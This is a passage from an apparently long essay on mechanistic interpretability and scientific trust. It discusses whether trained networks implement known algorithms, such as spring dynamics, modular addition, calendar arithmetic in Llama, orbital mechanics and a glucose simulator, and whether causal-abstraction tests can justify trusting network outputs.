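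It also helps to find which parts of the network write the variable and which read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for the residual stream in GPT-2. The heads that signal the position of the names wrote to the direction that DAS had found. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places like the residual stream, through which all the relevant information must pass. But Sutter and colleagues found their parasites in the residual stream, so searching there offers only partial protection.

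To test whether the network needs the supposed variable, researchers can remove it and compare the effect on accuracy with that of removing random subspaces. A large loss of accuracy supports the match, but a small loss is harder to interpret because the network may keep a second copy of the variable or compensate in some other way.

The best way to test rival algorithms is to use an intervention or input for which they give different outputs. If both pass in the layer that stores the four objects, a researcher can repeat the test in a later layer, where the network may have combined some of the objects and lost information required by one of the algorithms. New kinds of object can also distinguish the algorithms, if the network can process them.

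## Networks tested for known scientific and mathematical procedures

The algorithms in the examples so far mostly compare shapes, names or prices. To learn whether a network computes what a scientific theory requires, researchers have to test it against an algorithm taken from that theory. A few teams have come close to doing this with networks that predict the motion of springs and orbiting bodies or do arithmetic on a circle.

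### What makes an algorithm theory-like

A theory-like algorithm has the variables and steps of a scientific theory, or of a known method for solving the theory's equations, and covers the same range of cases as the theory.

A forecaster could search the archive for the ten past days most like today and average what followed. This procedure uses the right variables, such as temperature and pressure, but its steps don't follow any equation of motion. Planets illustrate the requirement about range. Under Kepler's first law, a planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so one can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it. This works well for one planet and one sun. Newton's law of gravitation also covers a planet pulled by two stars, where the procedure fails, so fitting ellipses is like Kepler's theory but not like Newton's.

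To rely on a network because it follows a theory, one needs the network to compute what the algorithm computes and the algorithm to describe the world. Causal abstraction tests only the first condition. Geiger and colleagues distinguish the claim that a system itself computes something from the common practice of simulating natural phenomena on a computer. For example, the humidity rule can describe a storm even if the storm computes nothing. The experiments behind the theory and the mathematics of numerical error support the second condition.

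Whether a network implements a procedure is a separate question from whether the procedure is accurate. A network could implement a climate model's tuned rule for clouds perfectly and be as wrong as the climate model about clouds in a warmer climate. Newton's law is right about Mars, but its accuracy doesn't carry over to a network that only fits ellipses.

In the studies below, the algorithm matches the world almost by definition, because the researchers either generated their data from the theory's equations or chose an arithmetic task. The open question is what the network computes.

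### A weight on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied the harmonic oscillator, which describes a weight bouncing on a spring. Its equation is

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where x is the weight's distance from rest, each dot means a rate of change over time, ω₀ sets how fast the weight swings, and γ is the damping that slows it. They trained 25 small transformers of different sizes. Each receives a series of positions and velocities at regular intervals and predicts the next pair. Nobody tells the transformer the frequency or the length of the interval, Δt, so it has to infer what it needs from the series.

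They compared the networks with three known numerical methods. If A is the matrix that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change, the methods are:

- linear multistep, which combines several recent states using the matrix AΔt
- Taylor expansion, which applies higher powers of AΔt to the latest state (they looked for the third power)
- matrix exponential, which multiplies the latest state by the matrix e^(AΔt)

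Without damping, the matrix exponential gives

x′ = x cos θ + (v/ω₀) sin θ and v′ = v cos θ − ω₀x sin θ, with θ = ω₀Δt

This is the exact solution of the equation, applied one step at a time. If ω₀ is 2, Δt is 0.5 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1, the next position is 0.54 and the next velocity is −1.68. The simplest multistep method, which assumes that rates of change stay constant during the step, gives 1 and −2. The difference mattered in the experiment because the intervals could be as long as a full swing, far too long for the approximate methods to be accurate.

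The table gives the results without damping.

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score for decoding the method's matrix from internal states (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between decoding score and the model's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in an internal state that the matrix explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
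| Share of models that still beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Only the last row involves interventions. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts an internal state from a method's matrix. They then replaced the real state with the predicted one and ran the rest of the network. In a second experiment, they changed Δt before computing the matrix and checked whether the network's predictions shifted as if the interval had changed. The matrix exponential did best in both experiments, by about a factor of ten in the first.

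This test is stronger than decoding but weaker than an interchange intervention, because the inserted state comes from a fitted formula rather than another run of the network, and a model passes if it does better than guessing. This standard is lenient, since 44 per cent of the models met it even for the two methods that Kantamneni and colleagues suspect the networks don't use. They attribute the overlap to the fact that all three matrices depend on the same frequency and interval. When they built artificial states from the matrix exponential alone, the other two methods scored about as well on decoding as they had in the real networks. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, perhaps together with something else.

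Most of the evidence disappears when the springs are damped. The matrix exponential explained at most 16 per cent of the variation in an internal state, barely more than the multistep method's 15 per cent, and all three methods combined explained less than a quarter. Yet a transformer trained only on springs that swing as they slow down could also predict heavily damped ones that return to rest without swinging. Only the textbook formula for the first case contains sines and cosines, so Kantamneni and colleagues infer that the network uses some numerical method that works for both, possibly one they hadn't thought of, but the algorithm remains unknown.

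### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but it could answer the others only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delay that researchers call grokking.

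According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to the number. It does this for five different circles.
2. For each circle, it combines the two numbers using identities from trigonometry, such as cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, where w is the angle that corresponds to one unit.
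3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) on each circle, which is highest when c is the correct sum, and adds up the scores with a weight for each circle.

A single circle would barely distinguish the right answer, because the right answer scores 1 and the two nearest points on a circle of 113 score 0.998. The right answer has different neighbours on each circle, so adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out.

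The team read much of this from the weights. The matrix that turns the last hidden layer into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines for the five circles, with an error under 0.55 per cent. The formula in step 3 explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the team replaced those scores with the formula's, the loss on test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. Similar measurements during training showed that the circle method grew steadily before the network could answer new sums.

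Removing frequencies is an intervention, so this evidence goes well beyond decoding. Removal tests which parts the network needs, but not whether changing a variable of the algorithm produces the predicted new answer. A swap test could check this by replacing the values for one circle with those from a different sum, leaving the other four circles unchanged, and comparing all 113 scores with those given by the formula.

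Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on sums that wrap around at 59 and found two procedures. Some networks used the method above, called Clock. Others used one called Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so that line identifies the answer.

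Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have a midpoint close to the centre and therefore produce weak scores. If a network uses Pizza, its confidence in the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention was held constant, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they reduced the networks' internal number codes to one circle, the first network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences, while the second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

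For the network that uses Pizza, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores on each circle, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Anyone who had tested only Clock might have thought it matched the network fairly well. A figure such as the 78 per cent for the oscillator is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is higher than the figures for the two rival methods in the table, but an untested method might do better.

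*The Clock and the Pizza* reports that small changes in a network's design or random starting weights can determine which procedure it learns from the same data, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), treats Clock and Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. In the networks, a group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular spacings, about four apart in one case, and several groups together identify the answer. Whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

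Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have a very different design but can also learn the trigonometric identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the identities in one trained on modular sums presented as pictures. The evidence is a Fourier analysis, which breaks the network's internal signals into waves of different frequencies so that they can be compared with the identities.

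### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Large language models also place months and weekdays on circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 works out "six months after August" by moving around the circle of months, and found that it uses ordinary addition instead. It first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The first tests used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which coordinates to swap. If the base input is "two months after April" and the source input is "six months after October", swapping only the month should give two months after October, which is December. Just before the neurons of layer 18 process the state at the last token, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was above 95 per cent for the starting month, weekday or hour, and also for the number of steps to add. Just after those neurons,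 IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the result became almost perfect. The network evidently combines its two inputs at that point.

These swaps don't distinguish addition around a circle from ordinary addition followed by a conversion, because both algorithms give December. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied states between different tasks, where the two algorithms predict different answers. They took the result from "six months after August" and inserted it into a plain addition problem. The network should answer 2 if it had added around the circle, and 14 if it had only computed the ordinary sum. It gave the ordinary sum in over 60 per cent of cases, including some in which it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same final month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers.

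Copying in the other direction also worked. When the state for 6 + 8 was inserted into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. These swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was lower for weekdays and hours, but still at least 40 per cent. Swaps between tasks also helped to explain Llama's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, its internal state contained the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases it added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

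Two other experiments don't depend on DAS having found the right coordinates for months. In the first, the team trained probes on plain addition to read the sum as positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, then used those probes to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the change tenfold, which suggests the probes capture only part of what later layers use. In the second, they found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the coordinates for the sum. Switching these off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

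Of the cases here, this is the closest to a full test of causal abstraction. Feucht and colleagues swapped the variables of a stated algorithm, found high IIA for its inputs, tested a rival algorithm where the two make different predictions, and identified neurons that carry out the computation. But the match is approximate, especially between tasks, and covers only the addition. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they tested only one model, on questions that count forwards. The algorithm is a known mathematical procedure that is correct by calendar convention, so the study does not test a scientific theory.

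### Predicting orbits without the force law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error. Newton's theory derives the same positions from the gravitational force

F = G m₁m₂/r²

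where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network's behaviour rather than looking for this force inside it. They argue that internal mechanisms are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model behaves on new data. They trained the network a little further on small datasets whose answers depend on the theory's quantities, then examined its predictions for other inputs. If it had organised its predictions around masses, velocities and positions, it should extend the examples according to those quantities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

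They also trained it further to predict the force itself. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

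The comparison is somewhat unfair because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which a network that sees only positions can hardly work out. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around the sun. However, missing information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all, since the positions determine the distance.

These results are only indirect evidence against the claim that the network uses Newton's law. Further training changes the weights, so the experiment shows what the network readily learns next, not which variables it was using before. The network might have computed a force in a middle layer but failed to bring it to the output. Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello suggest a different reason why networks can predict well without the full state. The researchers took networks that predict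 legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had apparently kept only what their original task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the orbit network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this poorly. A linear probe recovered the positions from the codes with an R² of only 0.86, too inaccurate to calculate a force that depends on distance.

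Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler task, with one planet and one time interval, and entered the coordinates directly as numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks better at recovering from their own errors. What they could decode then depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | R² for decoding force | R² for decoding the ellipse |
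|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They conclude that a network with a short memory learns Newton's method and one with a long memory learns Kepler's. The long-memory network also predicted more accurately over many steps, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The evidence stops at decoding, and in this task one can decode the force too easily. For short intervals, Newton's law implies that

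next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If a layer contains the two past positions and the network's prediction, a linear probe can recover the acceleration by subtraction, however the network reached its prediction. Acceleration is force per unit of mass, and all the simulated planets orbit the same sun, so the probe can also recover the force as Liu and colleagues measure it.

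An interchange intervention could show whether a network uses Newton's method to predict a planet's next position. Suppose the planet moves along a line away from the sun, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1/r² and the time step is 0.1. On the base input it has moved from 0.99 to 1.00, so its acceleration is −1 and its next position is 2.00 − 0.99 − 0.01 = 1.00. On the source input the planet is at 0.5, where its acceleration is −4. If researchers copy only the coordinates that encode acceleration from the source run into the base run, a network that uses Newton's method should predict 2.00 − 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.97. If the force can be read from the network's activations but the network doesn't use it, the prediction should stay at 1.00.

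None of the studies described here applies this kind of test to a network that is supposed to carry out a full scientific theory. Feucht and colleagues apply interchange interventions to addition. The work on springs and orbits concerns physical laws, but it relies on constructed states, probes or further training instead. Even a successful swap test on the orbit network would cover only one planet and one sun, a small part of what Newton's theory describes.

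### When there is no theory to test against

All these experiments began with a list of candidate procedures: three numerical methods, two ways of adding on a circle, Kepler's or Newton's laws. A low score can mean that the network uses no recognisable procedure, or only that the right one wasn't on the list, as may have happened with the damped spring.

Researchers at first lacked the right candidate algorithm for modular multiplication, in which numbers wrap around. When they analysed trained networks with the circles that had worked for addition, every frequency seemed to be involved, which suggested a less orderly procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the disorder came from the choice of circles. It replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 can be written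 as a power of 3. The number 2 becomes 3² and 4 becomes 3⁴, because each pair leaves the same remainder when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, as 8 does. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered and the neurons fell into clear groups, which indicates that the networks had been adding on a circle.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for orbits, since researchers can probe for force only if they already have the concept. They suggest adding a program that searches a network's internal states for simple relations and writes them as formulas. Saulus and colleagues' unsupervised method has a similar aim.

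Such a search would show that a network implements an algorithm, but not that the algorithm correctly describes the world. Centuries of independent evidence already support Newton's law when researchers find it in a network, but the only evidence for an unfamiliar formula may be the network's training data. In that case, the formula is a new scientific hypothesis, and researchers have to test it with observations outside the training data.

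## Can implementing a theory replace derivation from it?

Suppose researchers went further than the studies of springs and orbits, and found through interchange interventions that a trained network computes what a physical theory's equations require. It would take an argument with several premises to show that users could then trust the network's output as they would trust the output of a simulation derived from the theory.

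### An argument in five steps

Let T be a theory, D a range of conditions, A an algorithm and N a network. The case for trusting N then runs as follows:

1. T is well supported over D.
2. A computes T's consequences over D.
3. A is an abstraction of N on the inputs that researchers have tested.
4. N continues to agree with A on untested inputs in D.
5. Therefore N's outputs in D deserve the trust that people give to T's consequences.

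For a weather network, T could be the laws of fluid motion and A a numerical method for solving them. Experiments support premise 1, and swap tests support premise 3. Premise 2 rests on deriving A from T and analyzing A's numerical error. Someone therefore still has to derive a program from the theory, since the match only connects the network to that program.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4 alone. If A's outputs are T's consequences throughout D, and N's outputs are the same as A's, then N's outputs are T's consequences, whatever happens inside N. The outputs of a table of answers copied from runs of A would also be T's consequences, although looking up an answer involves none of A's steps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a real case in which a network's outputs agreed with an algorithm's but its internal workings did not match. Researchers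 trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related, using extra examples labelled by an algorithm. BERT then answered difficult new questions perfectly, but interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was very low at the places where they looked for the algorithm's variable.

The internal match therefore matters as evidence for premise 4, but simpler evidence is available. If people can run A as a program, they can compare its outputs with N's on any input in D, including weather that has never occurred, without looking inside the network. The swap test is worth doing only if it adds something to this comparison.

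### From tested inputs to untested ones

A swap test can add something because it separately checks how the network uses a variable. In the hand-built network for the pair task, the output depends on the objects only through two sums, one for each pair. Once every combination of the sums has been checked, the part of the network after the sums is known to work for any input that produces those values, including untried inputs. Swapping requires fewer inputs than there are combinations, and the difference grows with the number of values. If two variables can each take 100 values, swapping can create all 10,000 combinations from 100 well-chosen inputs.

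The network may still not turn a new input into the right values. Suppose another program converts pictures into numbers for the pair network. It converts the familiar shapes and faces into 0 and 1, but an upward arrow into 0.503 and a downward one into 0.500. If an input contains both arrows and two different shapes, the difference between the arrows is less than 1/199 of the difference between the shapes. This is the one case the network gets wrong, so it answers no instead of yes. The match was exact for shapes and faces but fails for arrows because the converting program barely distinguishes the two arrows. A new input can also affect the output by a route that bypasses the algorithm's variables, as when an unmapped coordinate changes only over land.

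An experiment in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* shows how badly the step from premise 3 to premise 4 can fail. Each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top right digit. If it is 4 to 6, the answer is the bottom left digit, and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom right. In the training images, some digits never appeared in some positions. For example, the top right digit was never 1, 2 or 3. The test used these missing combinations of digit and position.

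The team trained some of the networks with interchange intervention training (IIT). Unlike distributed alignment search (DAS), IIT adjusts the network's weights so that swaps have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts. The values in the table are percentages.

| Training | IIA on training pictures | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.80 | 99.10 | 0.00 |
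| IIT, swaps within one position | 99.47 | 99.41 | 0.09 |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 99.00 | 99.60 | 93.93 |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures made by exchanging quarters | 98.90 | 99.40 | 90.90 |

In the second row, the algorithm matches the network almost perfectly on the training pictures, but the network gets almost all other pictures wrong. Every swap took a digit from the same position in another training picture, so none put a 2 at the top right. Swaps between positions did put one there, and accuracy rose to 93.93 per cent, although IIA on the training pictures was slightly lower. The range of interventions evidently mattered more than the IIA score. The last row is awkward for supporters of internal tests, because extra pictures with correct answers worked nearly as well without any access to the network's internal state.

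In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues add that predicting unobserved behaviour also requires knowing how the network learns. They see one reason for optimism in that people describe tasks with short, general algorithms, and effective learning systems may favour the same kind of solution. That may often be true, but the ordinary network in the first row found a solution that was not general and was useless on the missing combinations.

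### Predicting which answers are right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests the more modest claim that once researchers have located an algorithm's variable in a model on ordinary inputs, they may be able to use it to tell which of the model's answers to unusual inputs are right.

The team mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and gave it five tasks. Two were familiar, the name task and the price question once put to Alpaca. The others were naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and naming the book a passage comes from after being told to pretend not to know Harry Potter. For each task, the team took an algorithm from earlier research, then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as using another currency sign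 or adding typos.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for the countries:

1. Collect ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, and use DAS to find the coordinates that hold the country.
2. Run the model on a new question, and record its answer and the values of those coordinates.
3. Copy the values into runs on many of the collected questions.
4. Score the new answer by how often these runs produce the same country.

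Suppose the model answers "France" to an unusual question about Lyon. If inserting the values recorded for Lyon while the model answers a question about Osaka changes that answer to "France", the model probably reached its answer about Lyon in the usual way. This test doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. They also compared it with probes, which are classifiers they trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions. The probe used the state at the end of the question.

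| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after (%) | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, another currency sign | 96, 91 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese instead of American | 98, 83 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Countries, question in Japanese | 90, 86 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exam questions, extra option claiming that the answer is A | 65, 55 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
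| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97, 92 | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage on prices depended on extracting the yes or no from the model's reply. When the team scored the opening words instead, the figure dropped to 0.624.

Counterfactual simulation helped most where changing the inputs reduced the model's accuracy most. In one series, the team put two example cities from a single country before each question. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89 per cent of the questions right, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and confidence to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. The older methods were more competitive on unaltered inputs. For the exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation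 0.785.

Higher IIA generally went with better predictions, until IIA came close to 1. Some states in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. A good match for one early variable is therefore only weak evidence that the output is correct.

These results give the five-step argument only limited support. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose changes that lowered accuracy. The harshest, a rewording of the name task, lowered it from 98 to 71 per cent, so premise 4 was false for more than a quarter of the inputs. They found a way to detect many such failures. Someone could replace premise 4 with a check on each input and rely only on the outputs that pass, but this would require many extra runs for every answer, and at scores around 0.8, many errors would still pass.

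The check can also miss errors because it compares the variable with the model's own answer. If the coordinates for Lyon wrongly encode Italy, the model answers "Italy", every swap produces "Italy", and the check doesn't detect the error. The same would happen if a weather network computed the wrong humidity and then used it correctly. The team's changes to wording, names and symbols also left the right algorithm unchanged, whereas a warmer climate would change the quantities themselves.

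It is also unclear whether a feature must play a causal role to predict behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, on artificial tasks, attention patterns on familiar data indicated which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data, even when the model did not use those patterns to carry out the rule. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) finds that models that succeed in one format tend to succeed in another when both formats engage the same units. The results do not yet explain why or show which computation the shared units perform. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still lists generalisation among the field's open challenges.

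### Building the algorithm into the network

A modeller who derives a program from equations has reason, even before running it, to expect that it will follow them, and tests it mainly to find mistakes. Researchers who inspect a trained network have no such reason, so their tests have to rule out every other algorithm that could produce the same results.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a program that follows A always passes a certain test, and one that doesn't follow A passes 10 per cent of the time. If derivation makes it 90 per cent likely before the test that a program follows A, passing raises this to 99 per cent. If a network has only a 1 per cent chance of having learned A, passing the same test raises it to about 9 per cent. Inspection can also reach 99 per cent if the network passes four such tests, but only if a network that hasn't learned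 A has an independent 90 per cent chance of failing each one. The work on parasite features showed that one false match can survive a whole series of similar tests.

IIT lies between derivation and inspection, because the researchers choose the algorithm in advance and train the network towards it. A network from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* is small enough to follow by hand. It should answer yes only if two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its hidden neurons are

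h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b, h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and it answers yes if their sum exceeds 1. All four ordinary answers are right. The chosen algorithm stores a in one variable and b in another, which the team assigned to h₁ and h₂. Take a base with a = 0 and b = 1, and a source with a = 1 and b = 0. After a swap of h₁, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers no, but the algorithm now holds two 1s and answers yes. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25 per cent. A single training step on this swap shifted the weights enough for all 32 to succeed, and the ordinary answers stayed the same.

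If the training loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. This is the closest training comes to a derivation, since it guarantees that the network matches an algorithm chosen for its connection to the theory. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and training uses only a sample of the pairs.

Training on swaps also reduces what a later swap test can show. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss a similar problem with benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, and cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. IIA is a target in IIT, and the digit network trained this way reached an IIA of 99.47 per cent. A fair test has to use kinds of swap that the training left out.

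Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, used IIT with an algorithm from science, a simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments. Its equations describe thirteen quantities, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. Esponera and Cinà built a network with one module for each quantity and trained it to predict a patient's blood sugar 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. Average errors were lower with IIT than with ordinary training at all four times, but the results of individual runs overlapped, and there were too few runs to test for statistical significance.

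Each premise of the argument has a weakness in this case. The team used the 2008 version of the simulator, whose predictions of low blood sugar do not fully agree with clinical trials, so the theory is less well supported in the range where mistakes can be most dangerous. The simulator moves forward in small time steps, whereas the network jumps to the final time. To make the two comparable, the team compressed the equations and removed terms that would have created loops. These changes noticeably altered the output, so the amended algorithm does not compute quite what the simulator does, though the output stayed within clinically acceptable limits. The match was only partial, because the loss for swaps fell but did not reach zero. All the test patients were simulated, so agreement on real patients remains unknown. Esponera and Cinà also warn that IIT passes any mistakes in the causal model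 on to the network.

### Why not just run the algorithm?

The glucose network raises an objection. If an algorithm matches a network exactly, the two always give the same answers, so the network seems redundant. One could discard it and run the algorithm, which people can read and check. If the match is not exact, the argument for trusting the network no longer holds as it stands.

One reason to run a network instead of the algorithm it implements is speed. Esponera and Cinà point out that simulators can need too much computing power for a wearable device such as an insulin pump. But their network saves time by skipping the simulator's small steps, which is why they had to change the algorithm. If a network exactly matches a faster algorithm, people can run that algorithm instead. Speed therefore favors the network only if it carries out the algorithm's steps with less computation than any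 program people know how to write. That is possible, because causal abstraction fixes the result of each step but not the arithmetic that produces it.

Another reply is that the test helps find faults. Esponera and Cinà broke the loss down by module and found it slightly higher for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin than for the other ten quantities, so an engineer would know to look there first. This is useful, but their network doesn't match exactly, so the example supports the test without answering the objection to exact matches.

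The best reply is that people often can't run the algorithm. For the handwritten digits, the algorithm follows the pointer but gets each digit's value from a list of labels for known pictures. It can't read handwriting, so it can't answer a question about a new picture without the network. Similarly, the known algorithm for Llama's month questions adds two numbers, such as 6 and 8, but doesn't explain how to get them from a sentence. People also use models like Llama for many tasks at once, and they can't replace one calculation inside the model with a separate program whenever it comes up.

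This reply doesn't help much with a weather network, which takes the same temperatures and pressures as a numerical model. The objection is therefore strongest for the scientific networks that most resemble simulations. For those networks, however, engineers can use the runnable algorithm to check premise 4 directly. They can run the slow numerical model on a sample of cases and use the network for the rest.

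### What an exact match would supply

Derivation gives a simulation's users transfer of evidence, reach, what-if answers, error control and fault location, each with the limits described earlier. An exact match established on part of D would provide some of these benefits much more fully than others.

Wherever the network matches the algorithm, evidence for the theory transfers fully to the network's output, because the two produce the same output. Researchers can also use the match to answer what-if questions about the algorithm's variables, arguably more directly than they could with derivation, because they have tested what happens when those variables change. They can't use it to answer what-if questions about quantities that the algorithm treats as fixed. In a simulation of orbits, the strength of gravity is a number in the program, and a modeller can double it. In a network trained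 on orbits that all obey the same gravity, that number may be spread over thousands of weights, leaving no single value to change.

If a network exactly matches the humidity rule, its users get part of error control, because the spurious mixing that the modeller calculated for the rule also applies to the network. The modeller can reduce this mixing by using a finer grid, but the network has no adjustable cell width, so reducing its error means training another network.

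An exact match also only partly helps to locate faults. When a forecast goes wrong, the match rules out the network's own computation as the cause and leaves the algorithm, the theory and the input data. Searching the algorithm and the theory for the fault then relies on the derivation of the algorithm. If no one has recorded that derivation, or if modellers have tuned the model's parts to one another for decades, the search is as difficult for the network as for the simulation.

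The main attraction of derivation for long-range projections was its reach. A derivation covers every step of every run, including runs that nobody has made. A match mostly lacks this reach. When established by sampling, it covers only the sample and any new inputs that demonstrably lead to internal values already tested. For a network small enough to analyse on paper, a proof could extend the match to all of D, as it did for the thirteen-variable pair network, but no one can yet do this for a large trained network.

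### Is a good record enough?

One could object that a network with a good record doesn't need reach from theory, as reliabilists such as Durán and Formanek argue for simulations. Several philosophers of deep learning also argue that science can do without knowing how a network works inside, though none of the three discussed here relies on accuracy alone.

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that scientists can use a model to understand the world without knowing how it works inside. The main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. A network that detects skin cancer in photographs has good links, because doctors already know that the look of a mole is related to disease. A network meant to detect sexual orientation from faces lacks such links. Sullivan is writing about understanding, not trust in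 forecasts, but her view suggests that evidence about the world can matter more than premise 3, and that a high score on test data is not sufficient, since both networks could have one.

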